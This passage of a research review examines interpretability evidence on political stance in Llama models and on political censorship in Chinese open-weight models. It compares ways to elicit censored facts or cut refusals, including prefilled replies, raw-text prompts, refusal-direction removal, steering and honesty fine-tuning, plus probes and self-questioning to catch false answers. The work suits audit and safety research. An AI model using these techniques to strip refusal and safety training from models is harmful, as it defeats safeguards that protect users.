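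The limit of 64 was necessary because nobody could read a tweet's politics from a list of tens of thousands of features. Tam first tried a more traditional SAE, which penalises feature activity without capping it, and more than 27,000 features were active on the average tweet.

### What the SAE found at layer 18

To see how much partisan information the SAE kept, Tam trained a probe on its 32,768 feature activations and compared it with the probe on the raw activations. At layer 18, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.911 and the raw probe 0.935, which means they put 8.9% and 6.5% of Republican–Democratic pairs in the wrong order. By the last layer, both reached about 0.94. Tam suggests that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle of the model and becomes concentrated in fewer features later.

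Tam then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the highest-weighted features in the SAE probe. All 30 tweets for feature 9036 lean Republican and attack the administration over issues such as the tax authority, immigration enforcement and censorship. All 30 for feature 19268 lean Democratic and are about voting rights and democracy. Feature 7612, also in the top ten, responds to heated language from either party, and its tweets split 16 to 14 between the two.

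These labels are plausible but imprecise. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam describes feature 19268 as progressive legislative advocacy, which is much broader than voting rights. Feature 12677 is labelled "social justice advocacy on abortion and guns", but in the base model it was also active on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and set out the evidence that different kinds of claims about features require. By their standards, a label based only on a feature's strongest examples has weak support. The label would have better support if researchers could use it to predict which new texts activate the feature, including texts chosen to be confusingly similar. Democratic attacks on the Trump administration would be a good test for feature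 9036, because they have the same angry tone as its strongest examples but come from the other party.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also stress that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent. Training can split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature can cover some of the cases that a broader one would otherwise cover. A "Democrats" feature might stay inactive on a tweet about Nancy Pelosi because a "Pelosi" feature already covers it. This caveat applies to Tam's comparison, discussed later, which relies heavily on inactive features.

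### General and topic-specific neurons

Researchers can also break political stance into components by looking at neurons, the individual units inside each layer's MLP. Zhang and colleagues studied why fine-tuning a model on one political topic changes its stance on others. For each of six topics, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers. They ran both copies on the same text and listed the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most. They called the neurons on all six lists general and the rest topic-specific.

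About 4.35% of all neurons were general and 0.65% were topic-specific, with most of them in the top layers. In four Llama and Qwen models, the researchers copied activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it generated answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected their own topic.

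These figures mean that about 87% of the neurons on each topic's list appear on all six lists. A shared left–right mechanism could explain the overlap, but so could the scoring method. The score is a raw difference in activation, so neurons with large activations may score highly whatever the fine-tuning teaches. Repeating the procedure with formal and casual answers to cooking questions would show how many of the "general political" neurons also score highly when the difference has nothing to do with politics.

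Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning provides some evidence that they contribute to spillover onto other topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing them reduced the average error that measures this unwanted change from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons gave an error of 0.69. Zhang and colleagues report a 20.6% reduction, which matches the absolute fall of 0.21, but the error fell by about a third relative to its starting value. So a good part of the spillover passes through these neurons, though most of it remains when they are frozen.

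### The same prompts before and after alignment training

Researchers cannot tell from a chat product's balanced replies whether the model has little partisan structure inside it or a lot that rarely affects what it writes. With the weights of both the base and instruct models, they can run the same text through each and compare activations at the same layer. The comparison makes sense because Meta trained the instruct model from the base model's weights.

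Llama 3.1's later training combined example conversations, selection of the best of several replies, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Tam calls all of this alignment training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each method.

*The Neutral Mask* uses 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be". Some concern history or science, and a few, such as one about the best way to cook a steak, have nothing to do with politics. Tam ran each prompt through both models and projected the activation at layer 18 onto the partisan direction. Positive scores are meant to indicate a Republican leaning.

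| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different SAE features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The two models' completions also differed. Given "Medicare for All would", the base model called the policy a disaster, while the instruct model described the proposal. Asked to continue a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, the base model wrote as if it were the organisation, while the instruct model listed the organisation's main issues. Tam also picked out five features with recognisable political content, including 9036, 19268 and 12677. They were occasionally active in the base model but never in the instruct model.

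Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text. This is plausible, because other researchers have reached similar conclusions about toxic language and safety training, but Tam's evidence has several weaknesses.

### Scores from a borrowed probe

Tam trained the probe on the instruct model. The direction it found may not mean the same thing in the base model, and Tam accepts that the base model's scores cannot be read as Republican or Democratic. So although the base model's activations vary more along this direction than the instruct model's, the comparison does not show that they vary more in partisanship.

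The size of the scores is another reason for doubt. In the instruct model, the average Democratic tweet scored −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080. The base model's score of 1.253 for "The Heritage Foundation promotes" is 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. The opening of a sentence about a conservative think tank is surely not that much more Republican than the average tweet by a Republican politician.

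Tam can solve this by training a second probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets. If the second probe had a similar AUC and direction, Tam could say that alignment training had preserved the structure. A high AUC with a different direction would mean that training had moved it.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied prompts designed to make a model change a correct answer, for example by mentioning that the user favours a wrong one. They gave the base and instruct versions of five models identical prompts and fitted directions separately in each version. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B changed its correct answer on 11 question pairs, and the instruct version did so on about 5,950.

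In four of the five model families, the signal specific to the cue was far weaker in the base model, and its direction barely resembled the instruct model's (average similarities of 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means identical). The exception was Qwen, whose base model deferred to the user even more often than its instruct model. Alignment training can therefore strengthen and redirect a concept as well as suppress it. Partisanship may well behave differently, because pre-training text is full of it, whereas a model could learn to defer to users mainly from conversations. A probe from the instruct model cannot be used to determine whether it does.

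### What silent features show

The complete inactivity of the five policy features is also less striking than it seems. On every input, a TopK SAE keeps the 64 most active of its 32,768 features and sets the rest to zero, even those that narrowly missed the cutoff. If all features were active equally often, we would expect only 0.8 activations from five features over 84 prompts, so it would be common to see none. The base model had at least seven activations, but six came from feature 12677, which also responds to breakfast and car buying.

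The features can also activate in the instruct model, so alignment training did not disable them. Tam trained the SAE on that model's activations for congressional tweets and identified the features by the tweets that activated them. The features are inactive on these prompts, which are short and mostly contain no partisan argument.

The prompt format might explain much of this. Instruct models normally receive text inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *The Neutral Mask* does not specify whether Tam used one or which token's activations Tam recorded. If Tam used the template and recorded the last token, as in the earlier work on tweets, then all 84 instruct prompts ended with the same marker, while the base prompts ended with different words. This would make the instruct activations more alike regardless of how alignment training affected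 partisanship, reducing both the range of scores and the number of active features.

Maczan's *As a Language Model* (2026) tested eight base models and their instruct versions with and without the chat template, to separate the template's effect from that of the weights. On questions about the model itself, disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of base replies, 36% of instruct replies without the template and 53% with it. In the middle layer, the instruct model's average activation without the template was only 38% of the way from the base model's to its own with the template, so the template accounted for more of this shift than the weights did. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their outputs, also found that comparisons of chat and base models were slightly more accurate without templates. Nobody has repeated Maczan's comparison with Tam's political prompts.

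### Where the 0.169 comes from

The instruct model's average score of 0.169 is on the Republican side of the scale, although Tam describes its texts as neutral. The SAE offers a way to break the score down. If w is the partisan direction and e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

h·w = b·w + (z₁d₁·w + z₂d₂·w + …) + e·w

Averaged over the 84 prompts, the decoder bias contributes 0.114 to the score (68%), the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. The bias is a fixed part of the SAE, so it adds the same 0.114 to every text, political or not.

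Tam interprets b as reflecting the average congressional tweet, and concludes that most of the offset comes from the data used to train the SAE. Tam is right that a constant doesn't indicate a view on policy, but the rest of the explanation does not fit the numbers. The average score of all the tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080, and 0.114 is above both. Unless Tam centred the two sets of scores differently, b cannot be the average tweet.

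The constant adds 0.114 to both models' scores, so it cannot explain why the instruct model's average is higher than the base model's average of 0.101. The difference must come from the features and the error.

About 34 features push a typical prompt towards the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push it the other way, by 0.191. Feature 32143 alone contributes about 0.03. Tam reports this as 79% of the features' net total, but that total is small only because large contributions cancel. The feature accounts for about 14% of the total push towards the Republican side.

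The tweets that activate feature 32143 most strongly contain numbered points, sources and statistics, on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Eighteen are Republican and two are Democratic. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal style, which alignment training encourages and which happened to be more common among Republicans in this collection. This reading is sensible, but it too rests on a few top examples. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the features accounting for most of the activity tend to be harder to interpret and more redundant. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt may be one of these.

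### Steering one feature at a time

To test whether the features affect the text, Tam added feature directions one at a time to the activations at layer 18 while both models completed 12 prompts. When feature 9036 was added at a strength of 6, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model described their aims. Tam takes this as evidence that training has stopped the policy features from affecting the text.

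The printed examples give less support for an effect in the base model than Tam suggests. With feature 19268, the progressive one, the base model's completion called diversity programmes a moral imperative, but its unsteered completion already called them a good idea. Its completions about abortion begin with "a right, not a privilege" both with and without steering. Steering clearly changes the base model's position only in the example with feature 9036. Tam writes that the pattern holds across prompts, but gives no ratings.

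Tam also points out that steering moves the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and infers that the instruct model's representations still respond. But this would be true of any two models. Adding αd to an activation changes its score by

(h + αd)·w − h·w = αd·w

and h drops out. The equal shifts are a property of the dot product and carry no information about either model.

Tam's earlier experiments are the biggest problem for the claim that training stopped the model's partisan structure from affecting its text. In those experiments, steering the instruct model along the whole partisan direction reversed its position on Medicare for All and the minimum wage, which should not have happened if the claim were true. *The Neutral Mask* mentions this result as a way of bypassing the model's guardrails, but that means the partisan structure can still affect the text.

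### Strength, direction and format

Tam may have steered more strongly in the earlier work, which could explain the conflicting results. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) explains that a steering strength is hard to interpret until it is divided by the typical length of the activations. In its experiments, a strength of 2 in a Llama model had effects similar to a strength of 60 in a Qwen model.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct talk about the Eiffel Tower by adding a single SAE feature, and found that the length of an activation in this model is roughly equal to its layer number. A strength of 6 at layer 18 is therefore about a third of the activation's length.

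| Experiment on the instruct model | Layer | Push as a share of activation length | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam, whole partisan direction | 18 | 15–30% | Some reversals of position |
| *The Neutral Mask*, one policy feature | 18 | About 33% | Little change |
| Louapre, one Eiffel Tower feature | 15 | Below about 33% | Almost none |
| Louapre, same feature | 15 | About 47–60% | Often mentions the tower, less fluent |

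The total strength was, if anything, greater in *The Neutral Mask*, so a weaker push does not explain the difference. But a single feature may need a stronger push than a whole direction. Tam stopped at 6, near the strength at which Louapre's feature was only beginning to work. The instruct model might have responded at 9, which Tam did not test.

Pushing along a single feature also moves the activation mostly in directions unrelated to party. At strength 6, feature 9036 raised the partisan score by 1.46, while the whole direction raised it by 12. A push of 6 along a direction of length 1 should raise the score by 6, so Tam's scale seems to be doubled, which would mean the feature moved the activation about 0.73 along the partisan direction. The earlier pushes of 15–30% moved it roughly 2.7 to 5.4. In the new experiment, Tam also pushed both models along the whole direction but does not print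 the resulting texts, which would allow the most direct comparison between the two papers.

The prompt format probably matters even more. In the earlier paper, the instruct model continued sentences as a web page might, with invented bylines. In *The Neutral Mask*, it replied like a chatbot. Given "Abortion access in America should be", it offered to provide "a neutral summary", and given "Medicare for All would", it started a new sentence explaining the proposal. This suggests Tam used the chat template only in the second paper, although neither paper states the format.

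If so, some of the neutrality that Tam attributes to alignment training depends on the template. The instruct model's earlier completion opposed Medicare even after Tam had removed the partisan direction. It is much closer to the base model's "disaster" than to the neutral description the instruct model wrote in the later paper.

A model can still be steered with the template on. Maczan raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of disclaimers from 52% to 70% under the template by adding one direction, and lowered it to 25% by subtracting the same direction. But a chatbot that has started listing arguments for and against may need stronger steering to take a side than one that is halfway through an opinion piece.

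A weaker form of Tam's conclusion could still be true. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changes a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. In the earlier example of a party signal p with no effect on the text, the activation might also contain a number q that could change the text but is normally zero. Adding a vector that changes both p and q would make the text partisan, even though p itself has no effect. Tam's partisan direction could work the same way.

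Tam is right that alignment training has not deleted partisan information from the instruct model, since a probe can still detect it. The claim that training disconnected this information from the model's writing is unproven. A better test would run the base and instruct models with and without the chat template, and shift their activations by the same fraction of activation length, both along the whole partisan direction and along single features. Raters would judge the texts without knowing which condition produced them. If the instruct model were harder to steer only with the template, that would suggest training changed how it handles conversations more than it changed the general link between partisan information and writing.

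### Why forced choices find a left lean

The balanced texts in *The Neutral Mask* seem to conflict with the many studies that find a left lean in language models. For example, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in all six models it tested, on three questionnaires. Tam's explanation is that questionnaires do not allow a balanced answer. A model that must agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" has to take a side, and its default choices happen to match positions scored as progressive. The same model can present both sides when it completes an unfinished sentence. Tam therefore suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of the questionnaire format.

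Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. They asked for short written answers to questions including those of the Political Compass, and most answers leaned left. But they instructed the model to reflect a political leaning, and the program that rated the answers could label them only "left" or "right", so a balanced answer was not an option even though the format was open.

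Other results fit less well. Gurgurov and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison in which Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 were more ideological in open answers than in multiple choice, where they often stayed neutral or refused. The open answers were also further to the right. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that earlier research found a left slant in sentence completions, a format close to Tam's, and that people who read models' free-text replies also perceived one.

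Whether a question is abstract or concrete may affect a model's answer as much as whether the model is forced to choose. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referendums. Both tests force a choice, so forced choice cannot explain the difference.

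Format alone also does not easily explain why base and tuned models differ on the same questions. *MillStone* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which base models were relatively unbiased and fine-tuned models leaned left. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a test with 1,498 US opinion questions on which base models leaned conservative and models trained on human feedback moved left. If both kinds of model face the same forced choice and only the tuned ones lean left, training must have affected their choices. Tam partly allows for this, writing that alignment training helps determine which side a model picks when it has to choose.

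The user's apparent identity also influences a model's answers. When the prompt in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* presented the user as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved to the right, and those that had leaned furthest left tended to move most. The paper attributes this to models inferring who would give them a political questionnaire and answering accordingly. A forced-choice question might therefore measure the model's inference about its user as well as its default answer.

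Tam's open prompts may also miss a lean that the questionnaires detect. A text can list arguments for and against abortion access while giving one side more space, better evidence or the opening paragraph, and Tam notes that such choices are never value-free. *The Neutral Mask* reports that all 84 instruct completions were neutral but does not measure these differences. Raters could compare the length and strength of the arguments on each side, and researchers could present the same statements to both Llama models as forced choices. If the instruct model chose the left-wing answer and also argued the left-wing case better in its balanced texts, the format would have hidden the lean without removing it.

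## Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models as a test of internal methods

Censorship is easier to study than a model's views on tax policy, because the model may have no "real" position on tax to check its answers against. What happened around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is a matter of fact, and a model that sometimes describes it correctly must have the information even when it gives a false account. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many strong models, so researchers can examine both a model's answers and its weights and activations.

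The developers have legal reasons to train their models this way. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe rules from August 2023 that require AI-generated content in China to follow "socialist core values". The regulator also reportedly requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

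Some of the censorship could come from a filter on the provider's servers, which a study of the weights would miss. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's avoidance of political questions carried over to models distilled from it (smaller models trained on its outputs). A server filter alone would not easily explain that, so at least part of the censorship is probably in the weights.

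### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of internal and external methods. Earlier tests mostly used models that researchers had trained to lie, and an artificial lie may be unusually easy to find. Censored models avoid this problem because their developers trained them for ordinary use.

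Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer scored close to 0, so questions that drew false answers were more likely to be kept than questions the model always refused.

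To establish the correct answers, they collected 20 replies per question from GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, and split them into single facts. They kept facts that appeared in at least three replies and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash, which left more than 1,500. For a question about how people in China remember Tiananmen, the facts include references to candles and the Goddess of Democracy.

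The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, collecting ten replies per question. Gemini 3 Flash gave each reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 and recorded whether it mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. The last two columns of the table pool the ten replies and count a fact as recovered if more replies mention it than contradict it.

| Method | Access needed | Honesty, 32B | Honesty, 8B | Facts recovered, 32B | Facts recovered, 8B |
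|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Any chat product | 42.8 | 17.2 | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | System prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| 16 truthful examples in the prompt | Control of the earlier conversation | 66.1 | 25.8 | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Opening words of the reply supplied | Control of the model's turn | 53.4 | 23.1 | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Plain text to continue, no chat template | Control of the raw input | 62.9 | 34.8 | 85.1% | 60.9% |
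| Steering towards truthfulness | Activations | 59.5 | 25.9 | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | Weights | 55.2 | 26.1 | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty | Weights or a fine-tuning service | 52.0 | 40.2 | 77.3% | 73.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0 for honesty and recovered 97.8% of the facts, though it had supplied those facts in the first place.

Neither kind of method had the highest honesty score in both models. Putting examples in the prompt scored highest in the larger model, and fine-tuning did in the smaller one. Steering, the only method in the table that works on activations as the model runs, scored lower than an external method in both. It might have done better with more tuning, since the researchers had only ten questions to tune it on. They also looked for censored facts with a sparse autoencoder, but most of its features just reflected the words in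 the text.

The two best external methods also worked on much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1-0528, the honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with examples in the prompt and to 82.6 with plain text. In Qwen3.5-397B, it rose from 27.1 to 50.5 and 75.6 respectively. The researchers did not try the internal methods on these models because of their size, which is a practical point in favour of external methods.

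None of the prompts or training data concerned the censored subjects, so Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the recovered facts came from the models themselves. This is mostly convincing, but a model that has started to write critically could guess some of these facts. If asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, for example, it could mention limits on the Uyghur language without having learned of any. The models also contradicted fewer facts, which suggests that guessing is not the main explanation. Asking them about invented crackdowns would show how often they guess.

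It is also unclear whether the successful methods make a model more honest. Examples from random conversations unrelated to truthfulness raised the score too, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Perhaps the censorship training mainly covered single questions in a standard chat, so any departure from that setting weakens the censorship.

### External methods that chat products do not allow

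An "external" method here is one that does not read or change the model's internals, but several of those in the table still need more control than a chat product gives. A hosted chat model normally puts the user's text into its chat template automatically, so the user cannot send plain text for the model to continue. Anthropic's API for its current models also rejects requests that supply the opening of the model's reply. Inserting earlier exchanges usually requires an API, because an app builds the conversation from what the user and the model actually wrote.

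With the two Qwen models, the researchers also switched reasoning off for all these methods, though the smaller model reasoned anyway. Customers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The finding that external methods matched internal ones therefore depends partly on the models being open-weight, which lets users control every token of the input. A customer of a closed chat model could reliably use only the honesty instruction, which was among the weaker methods, and the examples, which were among the stronger.

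### Asking the model whether it lied

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false answers instead of obtaining true ones. They compared two main approaches on the models' ordinary answers. In the first, they showed a model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The second used a linear probe on the activations, trained on 306 pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects, such as the blue whale. In each pair, one statement followed a user's request for accurate information and the other followed a request for false information.

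They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of truthful answers left alone. Guessing gives 50%.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model is asked whether its last reply was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

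Asking the model worked clearly better than the probe for the larger model and equally well for the smaller one, and anyone with a chat window can do it. This is a serious problem for the simple argument that researchers need internal access to detect deception. The probe does use less compute, because it needs only a weighted sum of activations, while the model may write a long assessment before giving its verdict.

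However, the 15-point gap in Qwen3-32B may make the activations seem less informative than they are. The probe caught 85.7% of the false answers, compared with 80.9% for asking, but it also flagged 43.0% of the truthful ones, compared with 8.3%. The researchers had calculated a threshold that would flag 1% of ordinary instruction-following text. If they used it here, it was far too low for political answers. A higher threshold would have missed more false answers but flagged fewer truthful ones, which could have raised the balanced accuracy. An AUC would be a fairer comparison because it does not depend on a threshold.

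The tie in the smaller model is also uncertain because the model may have produced only about 31 clearly truthful answers. The probe flagged 3.2% of truthful answers and asking flagged 29.0%, which match 1 and 9 out of 31. If so, a few different verdicts would have put one method well ahead.

The results of asking a model about its own accuracy also depend heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly about its last reply, it labeled 51.6% of its truthful answers inaccurate but only 20.5% of its false ones, which is worse than guessing. They could detect this because they knew the facts. An auditor who didn't would have two ways of asking that give opposite results and no obvious reason to trust either. A probe could help the auditor choose between them.

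The study also tested only one kind of probe, trained on unrelated statements. A probe trained on censored and truthful political answers might do better, but someone would first have to label those answers, and anyone able to label them could already do much of what the detector is meant to do.

### Political refusals and other refusals

Internal methods may be more useful for finding out how censorship works than for getting around it. For example, they could help test whether a model handles a question about Tiananmen through the same mechanism as a request for help with a crime. A shared mechanism would suggest that developers extended their safety training to politics, rather than training political censorship specifically, as separate mechanisms would suggest.

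Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction in each of eight instruct models that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. An activation's position along this direction corresponds fairly well to how likely the model is to refuse, and moving activations along it can raise or lower the refusal rate. They found the direction using harmful and harmless requests, so by itself it provides little evidence about political censorship.

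The researchers examined three reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering, but sometimes leave the reasoning empty. The table compares 513 harmful requests with 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

| Distilled model | Refused, harmful | Refused, sensitive | No reasoning, harmful | No reasoning, sensitive |
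|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

The models skipped their reasoning in 95–99% of political refusals but in only 10–19% of refusals of harmful requests. On another 33–44% of the politically sensitive prompts, they skipped their reasoning and answered without a refusal phrase, often in line with the Chinese government's position.

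Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and found a direction for it in the 7B model. Sensitive prompts lie furthest along it on average, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Moving activations the other way made the model reason again, so the direction affects the behaviour. In one example, the model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject. But a careful reader of transcripts could have found the difference between the two kinds of refusal without activations, because the empty reasoning is visible in the output. The same reader would have missed it in a closed model that hides its reasoning.

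García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tested whether political refusals can be separated from safety refusals by trying to reduce only the political ones. In Qwen3-Next-80B, steering cut refusals of politically sensitive prompts from 92% to 24%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99%. In two 4B models, political refusals fell to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other.

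They suggest that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately while the small ones merge them. That may be right, but the result also depended on how they estimated the direction. Refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92% with the other methods and training sets they tried on the 80B model. One estimate that separates the two kinds of refusal is enough to prove that they are separable in that model. A better estimate might separate them in the 4B models too, so the weaker results there don't rule it out.

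García-Ferrero and colleagues also question an earlier finding that refusal depends on a single direction. The signal was strongest in layer 42, where the projection correlated with refusal at 0.835. The ten largest entries of that layer's steering vector made up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, and they conclude that refusal is spread over many dimensions. But a single direction can have many non-zero entries, as the vector (0.6, 0.8) does. The 1.9% figure shows that refusal is not concentrated in a few coordinates, as expected under superposition.

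Another way to test separability is to measure the angle between the directions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared a political direction with a safety direction in five models and found them nearly at right angles in four. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, their similarity in an early layer was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set, so that result is hard to interpret. The paper also compares directions across models, but separately trained models don't share coordinates, so their political directions would have a similarity near zero even if both laboratories had built censorship identically. The similarity of 0.004 between Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B is therefore not a sign, as Frank takes it to be, that each laboratory builds censorship differently.

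### Fewer refusals are not always more facts

García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals but not whether the new answers were true. When Frank suppressed the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but answered accurately in only 1% of 96 cases. In 39%, it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model stores the facts and the censorship together.

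A simpler explanation is that the change was too strong. Ablation subtracts an activation's projection onto a direction once, while these experiments subtracted a multiple of it, which leaves a large component in the opposite direction. Such an abnormal activation could make the model produce nonsense even if it stored the facts elsewhere.

In three other models, suppressing the direction produced no wrong events, and Frank describes the result as accurate answers without censorship. But accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%).

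The same paper shows that perfect probe accuracy can be misleading. With 48 prompts and thousands of activation entries, probes perfectly separated political from non-political prompts, but they also separated food from technology prompts, and even prompts with random labels. A better test is to train the probe on five censored topics and test it on the sixth. Probes on eight models passed this test with 94–100% accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was among them, at 99%, so a model can represent a subject as politically sensitive without any Chinese censorship training.

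### Finding a censored subject without knowing it

All the methods so far require the researcher to know which subjects to ask about. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to remove that requirement. They trained a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary conversations, then looked for prompts where the two still differed. Ordinary conversations rarely touch on censored subjects, so the second model should not learn the censorship.

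Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the group on subjects sensitive in China scored 5.0 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, a clear signal. In DeepSeek-7B, it scored only 0.85 above. If the scores were normally distributed, about 100 of the 518 groups would score higher by chance, so an auditor would have missed the sensitive group. A comparison of Llama-2's base and instruct models showed no such signal. The researchers note that their method can locate an effect of later training but cannot show that the developer intended it.

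Nothing equivalent can be done through a chat window, and this may be a better argument for internal access than lie detection is. The evidence so far is one success and one failure. The researchers also added a few groups to the list by hand so that it covered subjects close to the behaviours they were looking for, which an auditor who did not know what to look for could not do.

### The 2026 refusal audit

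Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* how much a well-designed study can reveal without access to a model's weights or activations. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and gave ten models three versions of each, 216 prompts in all. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so that the request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

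The four main Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests about China, but 24% of the same requests about a foreign country and 28.5% about an invented place. General caution cannot explain that difference. The difference was smaller for American models, which refused 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the requests supported the government, they refused 54% of those to organise people and 24% of those to express an opinion. Political scientists have found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media, which has often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are more restrictive of criticism, refusing 42% of requests that criticised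 a government without organising anyone.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the form of the censorship changed. The Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, for example by sending the user to official channels. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these deflections. Frank found a similar shift over time. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 Chinese-language political questions, while two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none and got the highest possible score for following the party line, though those scores came from a single AI judge.

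The models might refuse mere criticism because they can't tell it from organising. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three complied, and they correctly classified criticism as not organising anyone in 95.2% of cases. As with the false answers about Tiananmen, a censored model can often correctly judge content that it won't produce.

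The fourth model, Doubao, refused even to classify most of the requests about organising people in China. This weakens the argument that asking a model is enough, because a developer can train the model to refuse classification questions too, or block them with a filter. A probe on the activations would still return a score, but running it would require Doubao's weights.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the weights from the provider's filters, or show what in a model's development caused the pattern. For models with public weights, running the experiment on a private machine would settle the first question without any interpretability work. Activations could help with several others:

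- **Refusal and deflection.** If a model's activations lie equally far along its refusal direction when it deflects in Chinese and when it refuses in English, the two are probably one mechanism with different wording. A much lower value for deflections would suggest that it learned them separately.
- **China and elsewhere.** Since the versions of a request differ only in a few names, a researcher could copy the activations at those names from the Chinese version into the foreign one, layer by layer, and see where the model starts to refuse.
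- **Criticism and organising.** A probe could show whether the model already represents this distinction while it is refusing, or only works it out when someone asks for a classification.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) ran an experiment close to the second one, copying the activations of single attention heads in Qwen3-8B between censored and matching harmless prompts. Of the ten heads tested, one in the middle of the model had the clearest effect in both directions. Switching it off weakened five of six later heads that push towards refusal. On censored prompts, this head mostly attends to the sensitive word.

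The effect is very small. Replacing that head's activation closed 1.1% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and adding it to a harmless prompt produced 0.3% of the gap. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts when the corresponding head was switched off, and 26 heads had to be changed to reduce the refusals to 18. The head may help to start a refusal, but most of the mechanism must be elsewhere in the model.

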